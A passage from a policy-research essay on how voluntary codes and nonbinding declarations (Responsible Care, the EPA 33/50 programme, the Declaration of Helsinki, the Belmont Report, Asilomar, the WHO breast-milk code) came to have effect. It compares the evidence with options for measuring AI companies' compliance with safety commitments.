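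Research on Nordic countries supports both points. *Internationalization of Protected Areas in Norway and Sweden* finds that these two similar countries responded in much the same way to binding rules on nature protection, but differently to nonbinding norms. The nonbinding norms strengthened traditional conservation in Sweden and sustainable use by local communities in Norway, mostly supporting ideas that were already popular in each country. Soltvedt's *Soft Law, Solid Implementation?* studies how Norway carried out six nonbinding recommendations of the Arctic Council. It challenges the assumption that such recommendations have little effect, and examines whether precision, monitoring and the involvement of affected groups make a difference.

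These are small sets of cases, mostly from wealthy countries with capable administrations. If the pattern holds for AI, we would expect a declaration to have the most influence where the government already agrees with it and the least where the government would have to change direction.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the chemical industry. The industry's main US association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. Every member of the association had to adopt it, but companies chose their own targets and assessed their own progress. When King and Lenox evaluated the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

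King and Lenox had emissions data from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies for the years 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996, so the others could serve as a control group. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant with others of its kind:

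relative emissions = E − E*

E is the plant's weighted emissions, and E* is the amount predicted for a plant of its size, in its branch of the industry, in that year. A positive score means the plant had higher weighted emissions than predicted.

Members were larger and better known than other companies, and they polluted more than companies of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry, but members did not lead the decline. After 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 points among members. The two groups had improved at similar rates before 1990, which makes this difference-in-differences comparison more credible.

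King and Lenox suggest that some companies joined for protection, since membership made a dirty company harder to distinguish from a clean one. They also offer a more favourable interpretation, that Responsible Care drew public attention to non-members and made them improve. In that case, the non-members used as a control group would not show what would have happened without the programme.

Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. When the researchers adjusted for fixed differences between companies, members still seemed to improve more slowly relative to their branch, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left.

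*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studies Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. To account for companies choosing whether to join, the paper predicts membership from factors that should not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. For instance, local pressure over a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey may make joining more attractive to Dow without directly reducing pollution at its plant in Louisiana. This method fails if Dow uses the same new technology at both plants. In data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while average pollution was falling by 4% a year.

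The size of that estimate depends on the method. An earlier version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no average effect on pollution in most tests and increases of 7% to 9% in a few. No version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

From 2005 the association required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. The White House accord of September 2026 contains a similar provision for AI companies. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents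 either. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing risks, which it can have without setting demanding targets.

King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and on impartial evaluation. He also cites a government report that credits his and Lenox's research with helping to improve Responsible Care. If so, measuring the programme helped change its rules, although the studies of certification found no further gain.

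### The 33/50 programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its 33/50 programme in February 1991. It asked companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Companies faced no penalty for refusing or dropping out. Of 10,167 eligible companies, 1,294 joined, and they accounted for over 60% of the releases in 1988. In the programme's final record, EPA (1999) reported that total releases had halved by 1994, a year early. From 1988 to 1995, participants cut their releases by 64% and non-participants by 40%.

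The gap of 24 percentage points may overstate the programme's success because the baseline year was more than two years before the launch. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors, found that about 40% of the reductions up to 1992 had happened before the programme began, and that non-participants were responsible for about 26%. EPA's own totals allow a comparison of the average yearly decline before and after the launch.

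| | Before the programme, 1988–1990 | During the programme, 1990–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10.8% a year | 14.6% a year |
| Non-participants | 3.6% a year | 8.5% a year |
| Difference | 7.2 points | 6.1 points |

Participants were already reducing their releases faster than other companies before anyone invited them to join, and the gap did not widen afterwards. On this simple test, the programme had no effect on the companies that joined.

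A different control group gives a more favourable result. From 1988 to 1990, releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 15% and releases of other reported chemicals by 14%. From 1990 to 1995, releases of the 17 fell by 47%, compared with 25% for the other chemicals. Part of this gap comes from the Montreal Protocol, a binding ozone treaty that required countries to phase out two of the 17. But EPA found that releases of the remaining 15 fell by half between 1988 and 1995, compared with 36% for chemicals outside the programme.

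Some cause specific to these chemicals therefore reduced them at companies inside and outside the programme. It may have been the programme itself, since EPA wrote to thousands of companies that never joined, or the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which led companies to expect strict limits on many of the same substances.

Studies of individual plants also disagree. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, examined 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined the 33/50 Program. Some of the plants had also made their own commitments, but this was not associated with lower releases. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that participating plants cut releases significantly faster. The estimated effect was smaller when they counted plants as participants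 because their company had joined.

The difference probably comes from the control groups. Vidovic and Khanna compared plants within participating companies, which removes differences between companies but could hide an effect if a company made cuts at all its plants. An earlier version of Bi and Khanna's study also included plants of companies that never joined, which avoids that problem but makes it harder to rule out differences between companies as the explanation. Innes and Sam (2008) point out that some companies may also have been motivated by the hope of fewer inspections, although EPA said it offered no such reward.

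The evidence leaves room for a modest effect, but most of the headline reduction can't be credited to the programme with any confidence.

### The data that made these studies possible

All of these emissions studies used the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986. Since 1987, factories above certain sizes have had to report their releases of listed chemicals each year, so the inventory covers companies whether or not they join a voluntary programme. It also started before Responsible Care and 33/50, so researchers had a baseline.

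Vidovic and Khanna chose the inventory partly because earlier research had found that companies' voluntary greenhouse gas reports were biased in their own favour. Scores for AI companies' compliance with the White House commitments have the same weakness because they rely on voluntary disclosure. King and Lenox wrote that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. They concluded that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can measure a company's performance and impose sanctions.

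There is no equivalent inventory for AI, but several kinds of data could do part of its job.

| Data | Covers companies that signed nothing? | Baseline before the 2026 accord? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Yes, where a law requires them | Yes | Describe plans, not results |
| Incident reports to California | Yes, above the computing threshold | From January 2026 | Secret, with only anonymized summaries due |
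| Auditors' reports under the accord | No | No | No known duty to publish |
| Repeated outside tests of released models | Yes | Yes, if old versions remain available | Miss internal use and security |

Repeated outside tests of AI models come closest to plant-level data. Researchers could give every new model the same tests, for example on whether it helps with cyberattacks or breaks out of a restricted environment, and publish the results by model. Because a company releases many models, much as a chemical company owns many plants, this would provide more observations than there are companies. Models from one company would still not be independent cases, and developers might train their models to pass the tests.

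California's incident reports would be the better measure of actual harm. Because they began about nine months before the accord, researchers could compare signatories with other developers before and after September 2026 if the state gave them confidential access to reports that identify the companies. They would have to weight incidents by severity, as King and Lenox weighted chemicals by toxicity, and adjust for how widely each company's models are used, since wider use would itself lead to more incidents.

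Governments can weaken even a legal duty to report. Years after the 33/50 programme ended, EPA issued a rule that, according to GAO, would have let more than 3,500 plants stop reporting details of their releases to the Toxics Release Inventory. As a result, more than 22,000 of the inventory's nearly 90,000 reports might no longer have been available. Congress reversed the rule in 2009.

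## Research-ethics and health declarations

The environmental texts that became binding mostly did so through treaties. Declarations on research ethics and health have gained force in more varied ways, because regulators, research funders and journal editors can each make compliance a condition of something researchers need. Several laws in this field also name the exact edition of the declaration they use, which makes it possible to trace individual clauses over decades.

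### The Declaration of Helsinki in US drug rules

The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 as ethical guidance for research on people. Its best-known principles are informed consent and review of each study by an independent committee. Governments did not negotiate the Declaration, and the association can't punish a researcher who ignores it.

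US regulations nevertheless gave the Declaration legal consequences. Companies seeking Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval for a drug often rely on trials they ran abroad. FDA's *Human Subject Protection* (2008) describes the earlier rule for foreign trials conducted outside the agency's advance authorisation procedure. These trials had to follow the Declaration's 1989 edition or the host country's law, whichever protected participants better. A company that did neither could not count on using the results to support a US application.

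FDA Law Blog's *Fighting Back Against “The Constant Gardener” Perception* notes that this part of the regulations covers only a minority of studies. Trials that went through the advance procedure had to meet FDA's own standards, such as those in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1981), and did not have to follow the Declaration. Most participants in trials for the US market would therefore have had similar legal protection without the Declaration. The reference to it mattered most for people in countries with weak research laws.

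### Laws tied to old editions

The World Medical Association has revised the Declaration of Helsinki many times. TRREE, a research-ethics training site, lists the 2024 edition as current and the 2013 edition as rescinded. Laws that cited a specific edition did not change when the association issued a new one.

| Law | Place of the reference | Edition named | Latest edition at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
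| US medical-device rule, 1986 | Condition for accepting foreign data | 1983 | 1983 |
| US drug rule, as it stood until 2008 | Condition for accepting foreign data | 1989 | 2000, amended in 2004 |
| EU Directive 2001/20/EC | Recital | 1996 | 2000 |
| EU Directive 2005/28/EC | Article 3 | 1996 | 2000, amended in 2004 |
| EU Regulation 536/2014 | Recital 80 | 2008 | 2013 |

In 2005, a company that tested a drug and a medical device in Europe for the US market had to deal with three editions, none of them current. The FDA had issued its device rule when the 1983 edition was new, and the FDA still applied that edition to devices after it had changed the rule for drugs. (It dropped the reference for devices in 2018.)

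All three EU laws cited an edition that the association had already replaced. The 2014 regulation probably did so because the European Commission proposed it in 2012, when the 2008 edition was current, and nobody updated the reference during the negotiations. Outdated references can help researchers identify which text the drafters used.

### Why the US regulator dropped the reference

In 2004 FDA proposed to replace the Declaration with good clinical practice, a standard for designing, running, monitoring and reporting trials. The final rule took effect on October 27, 2008. The agency gave three main reasons:

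- Good clinical practice sets out in more detail who is responsible for what, including monitoring a trial and reporting harm to participants.
- It also covers the reliability of the data, while the Declaration condemns badly run trials without explaining how to prevent them.
- The association could revise the Declaration without FDA's agreement, so companies might be unsure which text applied.

The third reason applies to any law that refers to an outside text. A law that names one edition becomes outdated, but if it refers to the latest edition, as the Texas clause on NIST's profile does, an outside body can change what the law requires. FDA avoided both problems by writing its own definition.

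FDA also disagreed with parts of the 2000 edition. Under paragraph 29, researchers should test a new treatment against the best current one, and could use a placebo (an inactive treatment) where no proven treatment existed. FDA considered this inconsistent with US law, which requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations". Paragraph 30 would have assured participants of access to the best treatment after the study. FDA said this was a health-care policy matter outside its mission.

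Opponents thought the real reason was the dispute over content. Public Citizen, a US consumer group, wrote in its *Letter Urging FDA Not to Undermine the Declaration of Helsinki* that the agency had long wanted to weaken the Declaration's authority. FDA's reply partly supports this view, since it explains that the agency could not update the reference if a new edition conflicted with US law. Confusion over editions would have been a reason to adopt the current one, but FDA didn't because it objected to that edition.

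The next table compares the edition FDA rejected with the rule it adopted.

| Subject | Declaration, 2000 edition | US drug rule from 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | Yes | Yes, with an exception for some emergencies |
| Review by an independent committee | Yes | Yes, before and during the trial |
| Comparison with the best current treatment | Yes, in paragraph 29 | No |
| Access to treatment after the trial | Yes, in paragraph 30 | No |
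| Conflicts of interest | Yes | Left to other FDA rules |
| Publication of results | Yes | Left to a 2007 law that covers certain trials |
| Monitoring and record-keeping | Little detail | Detailed |

FDA kept the two principles that regulators already shared and dropped the new, costly ones. Some commenters asked the agency to require both texts, since companies had followed both in the past, but it refused.

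The Declaration still influences the new rule indirectly, through a 1996 international guideline on good clinical practice. FDA's definition is consistent with that guideline, whose first principle refers to ethical principles "that have their origin in the Declaration of Helsinki". A citation search of the rule itself would not find this influence.

FDA also argued that the United States was not alone, and correctly noted that the EU's 2001 directive mentioned the Declaration without making it binding in the articles. But Article 3 of the European Commission's *Commission Directive 2005/28/EC* (2005) said trials "shall be conducted in accordance with" the 1996 edition, and member states had to write this into national law. The Declaration was therefore becoming more binding in Europe while FDA was preparing to remove it.

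The EU later moved in the same direction as the United States. The binding duty in its 2014 regulation is to follow the trial's protocol and good clinical practice, while a recital describes the regulation as in line with the Declaration's 2008 edition. The EU's legal database still marks the 2005 directive as in force, but EU trials now run under the 2014 regulation, so the directive's Article 3 probably has little practical effect. A researcher who checked EU law only in 2006 would have counted the Declaration as codified, but it now appears mainly in the recitals.

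### The Belmont Report

The Belmont Report of 1979 was better placed to influence US rules because a statute had created the body that wrote it. In 1972 the press revealed that government researchers had for decades left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which set up a national commission to identify ethical principles for research on people. The act also required the health secretary to publish the commission's recommendations and either act on them or explain publicly why not. The EU's ethics guidelines and California's report on frontier AI also had official sponsors, but no law required anyone to respond to them.

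The Belmont Report connects three principles with practices. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires weighing risks against benefits, and justice requires fair selection of participants. The commission that wrote it asked the US health department to adopt the whole text as a statement of policy, and proposed no specific rules in it. Its detailed proposals on review committees were in a separate 1978 report. In January 1981 the department revised its rules on the research it funded, and the FDA issued its own consent rules the same week. A group of federal departments and agencies adopted a common version in 1991.

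The department required committee review and consent in May 1974, before the commission existed, so those requirements did not originate with the Belmont Report. The commission more plausibly influenced the 1981 requirement that review committees check whether participants are selected equitably. That requirement matches the principle of justice, and the 1974 rules contained nothing similar. Even for this requirement, the 1978 report is a more direct source than the Belmont Report.

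The common rules adopted the Belmont Report's content long before they cited it. The 2017 version requires officials who decide whether a project falls under the rules to use their judgment in line with the report's principles. The commission that wrote the report had dissolved in 1978, so nobody could issue a new edition that conflicted with US law. This made the report safer to cite than the Declaration of Helsinki, but it also meant that nobody could update it to address new kinds of research.

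### Recombinant DNA and research funding

Funding can also give a text force. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, where researchers would later draw up the 2017 AI principles. The 1975 participants recommended that most of the work resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk, including special laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

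The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based on this approach in June 1976, 16 months after the conference. Scientists with NIH grants had to follow them or risk losing their funding. NIH later extended the guidelines to all recombinant DNA research at any institution that received NIH support for such work, including projects it did not fund.

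NIH could enforce the guidelines only through its funding, so it could not compel private companies to follow them, though they could do so voluntarily. Members of Congress introduced several bills in the late 1970s to cover all laboratories, but none passed. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines legally binding on every laboratory in the city.

NIH had set up its advisory committee on the subject in October 1974, four months before the conference, so it would probably have written guidelines even without the conference. But Berg's group had asked for the committee in its letter, so the evidence of influence is stronger for the letter and conference together than for the conference alone. The guidelines may also have weakened the case for a statute, as critics of AI pledges would expect, although new evidence that the experiments were less dangerous than scientists had feared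 reduced demand for one too.

### Scoring laws against the breast-milk code

The best tool in this field for measuring codification comes from infant nutrition. In 1981 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes. The Code restricts how companies promote infant formula, bottles and teats, including through advertising and gifts to health workers. It is a recommendation, so it binds companies only where governments turn it into law.

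For *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2024), WHO, UNICEF and the International Baby Food Action Network (IBFAN), a campaigning organisation, scored every country's law against the Code. A legal consultant compared each law with a standard checklist in which each provision is worth a set number of points.

| Category | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Products the law covers | 20 |
| Promotion to the general public | 20 |
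| Engagement with health workers and health systems | 15 |
| Labelling | 15 |
| Monitoring and enforcement | 10 |
| Information and educational materials | 10 |
| Promotion in health-care facilities | 10 |

Countries with at least 75 points count as substantially aligned with the Code, those with 50 to 74 as moderately aligned, and those below 50 as having "some provisions". A country that relies on voluntary agreements counts as having no legal measures, so the scores measure codification and leave out soft law.

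As of March 2024, 146 of WHO's 194 member states (75%) had a law containing at least part of the Code, but only 33 (17%) had laws substantially aligned with it. Another 40 had moderately aligned laws, 73 had laws with some of its provisions, and 48 had no legal measures. A researcher who checked only whether a country had adopted the Code in law would count Papua New Guinea as a success, although its law covers bottles and teats but not formula.

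The number of countries with some law rose from 103 in 2011 to 135 in 2016, according to the Indian magazine Down To Earth. UNICEF's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2020) counted 136.

Progress towards full alignment is harder to measure. The 2016 report credited 39 countries with enacting all the Code's provisions, but in 2024 only 33 counted as substantially aligned. This drop doesn't mean that countries weakened their laws, because WHO and its partners have used a much stricter scoring system since 2020. The 39 countries could not all have passed the present test in full, since only Burkina Faso and Ethiopia had all the labelling provisions in 2024.

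In the European region, 46 countries fall into the "some provisions" class, largely because one EU directive applies to all member states and several associated ones, so their provisions do not reflect 46 separate decisions.

Research can change the totals without any new law, as the Western Pacific scores show. In 2024, five countries there were substantially aligned. By February 2026, eight were, according to WHO Western Pacific's *Breastfeeding for a sustainable start in life* (2026). But some countries had only identified older laws that earlier reports missed, and the region's total had grown from 26 countries to 28. Singapore moved out of the "no legal measures" class in 2024 for a similar reason, because its food regulations had contained relevant rules since 2019.

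### What the scores leave out

A country's law can score 90 without any provisions for monitoring or enforcement, because these are worth only 10 points. Of the countries with legal measures, 64% specify penalties for violations, but only 18% explain how officials should decide on and impose them. Only 59% identify who monitors compliance. The report may underestimate these figures, since some countries put enforcement rules in other laws.

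There is some evidence that enforcement matters for conduct. Where the law contains at least three of the provisions on monitoring and enforcement, mothers exclusively breastfeed 53% of infants under six months on average, compared with 27% where it contains none. *World Breastfeeding Week* (2026), from PMNCH, a WHO-hosted partnership for maternal and child health, reports a similar gap between countries with substantially aligned laws (54%) and those with no legal measures (24%). WHO's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2026) also finds an association between stronger laws and breastfeeding.

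None of these comparisons shows that the laws caused the difference. Alignment with the Code is highest in the African, Eastern Mediterranean and South-East Asian regions, where incomes, formula prices and hospital practice also differ from other regions. PMNCH lists paid maternity leave and counselling among the measures that raise breastfeeding rates, and governments that care about the Code may adopt those too. A difference-in-differences study of countries that passed their laws in different years would be better evidence.

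Many of the Code's provisions, such as its ban on labels with pictures that idealise formula, are so specific that borrowing is the obvious explanation for a match. But WHO and UNICEF also supply model laws and legal advice, so it is hard to separate the effect of the 1981 text from that of four decades of work to promote it.

The scoring standard can also change. It covers later World Health Assembly resolutions as well as the original Code, and the Assembly adopted another in 2025, on digital marketing. If the checklist is expanded to include it, a country could lose points without changing its law.

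A similar instrument for AI would need a declaration specific enough that researchers could count its provisions. The Seoul commitments would suit it better than the seven EU requirements. Researchers could score SB 53, the New York and Illinois laws, and the EU code on each Seoul promise, giving fewer points where a text requires only a description and more where it requires action. They should score enforcement separately, so that a detailed law with no regulator to enforce it isn't mistaken for a strong one.

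### The UNESCO bioethics declaration

UNESCO's Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights, which governments adopted in October 2005, has had less visible influence than the Declaration of Helsinki. It had more official backing, since states negotiated it, and it covers broader subjects, such as social responsibility for health and sharing the benefits of research.

In 2008 the political scientist Adèle Langlois used documents and interviews to compare the principles of the UNESCO declaration with bioethics guidelines and practice in Kenya and South Africa. Langlois found that the principles needed adapting to national conditions before anyone could apply them meaningfully. The Declaration of Helsinki and other guidelines already covered research ethics, so Langlois suggested that the UNESCO declaration might add as much through the training and support that followed it as through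 its wording. This early study of two countries can't establish what happened elsewhere or later.

The difference from Helsinki probably has more to do with who used the texts than with their quality. A drug company that ignored Helsinki could lose the use of its data in a US application, while ignoring the UNESCO declaration had no comparable consequence. UNESCO has followed its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics by helping governments assess how prepared they are for AI. Researchers could check whether countries that completed these assessments went on to pass more AI rules than similar countries that had not.

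### Journals, ethics committees and courts

Journal editors can change conduct quickly because researchers need to publish. In 2004 a committee of leading medical editors announced that their journals would publish a new trial only if researchers had registered it in a public database before enrolling patients. The editors wanted to stop companies from hiding unfavourable results. The main US registry grew from about 13,000 trials in May 2005 to nearly 23,000 in October, as the editors' deadline passed. A scandal over unpublished antidepressant trials had also put pressure on companies, but it does not explain why so many registrations came in those few months.

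Journal editors were already enforcing trial registration when Congress widened the legal duty to register trials in 2007 and the World Medical Association added registration to the Declaration of Helsinki in 2008. A researcher who compared the 2008 Declaration with the EU's 2014 regulation, which also calls for registration before a trial starts, might miss the editors' role and credit the Declaration with the idea.

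Ethics committees enforce principles in each study they review. Both US and EU rules require their approval, so a committee can stop a study by refusing it. Courts have also used the Declaration directly. In *Abdullahi v. Pfizer* (2009), Nigerian families sued over a 1996 antibiotic trial, alleging that the company had tested children without informed consent. A US appeals court allowed the case to proceed and cited the Declaration, among other texts, as evidence of an international norm against experiments without consent. The parties later settled, so the court never decided whether Pfizer had broken that norm.

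| Route to force | What a researcher or company can lose | Does it exist for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference in a regulation | Approval, or a legal defence | Yes, as in the Texas clause on NIST's profile |
| Funding conditions | Grants | Mostly for publicly funded research |
| Journal and conference rules | Publication | Partly: some conferences require authors to discuss ethics or social impact |
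| Ethics committees | Permission to run a study | Mainly where researchers study people |
| Courts | Damages | Possible, if a court treats a common safety practice as evidence of reasonable care |

The routes that worked best in medicine are weakest for the largest AI developers. These companies fund their research privately and can release a model without publishing a paper. Training a model usually doesn't count as research on human participants, so an ethics committee may never see the project. Above all, a drug company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell its product, but US law requires no such approval to release an AI model, except in fields such as medical devices. Regulators therefore lack the power that made the Declaration of Helsinki matter to drug companies.
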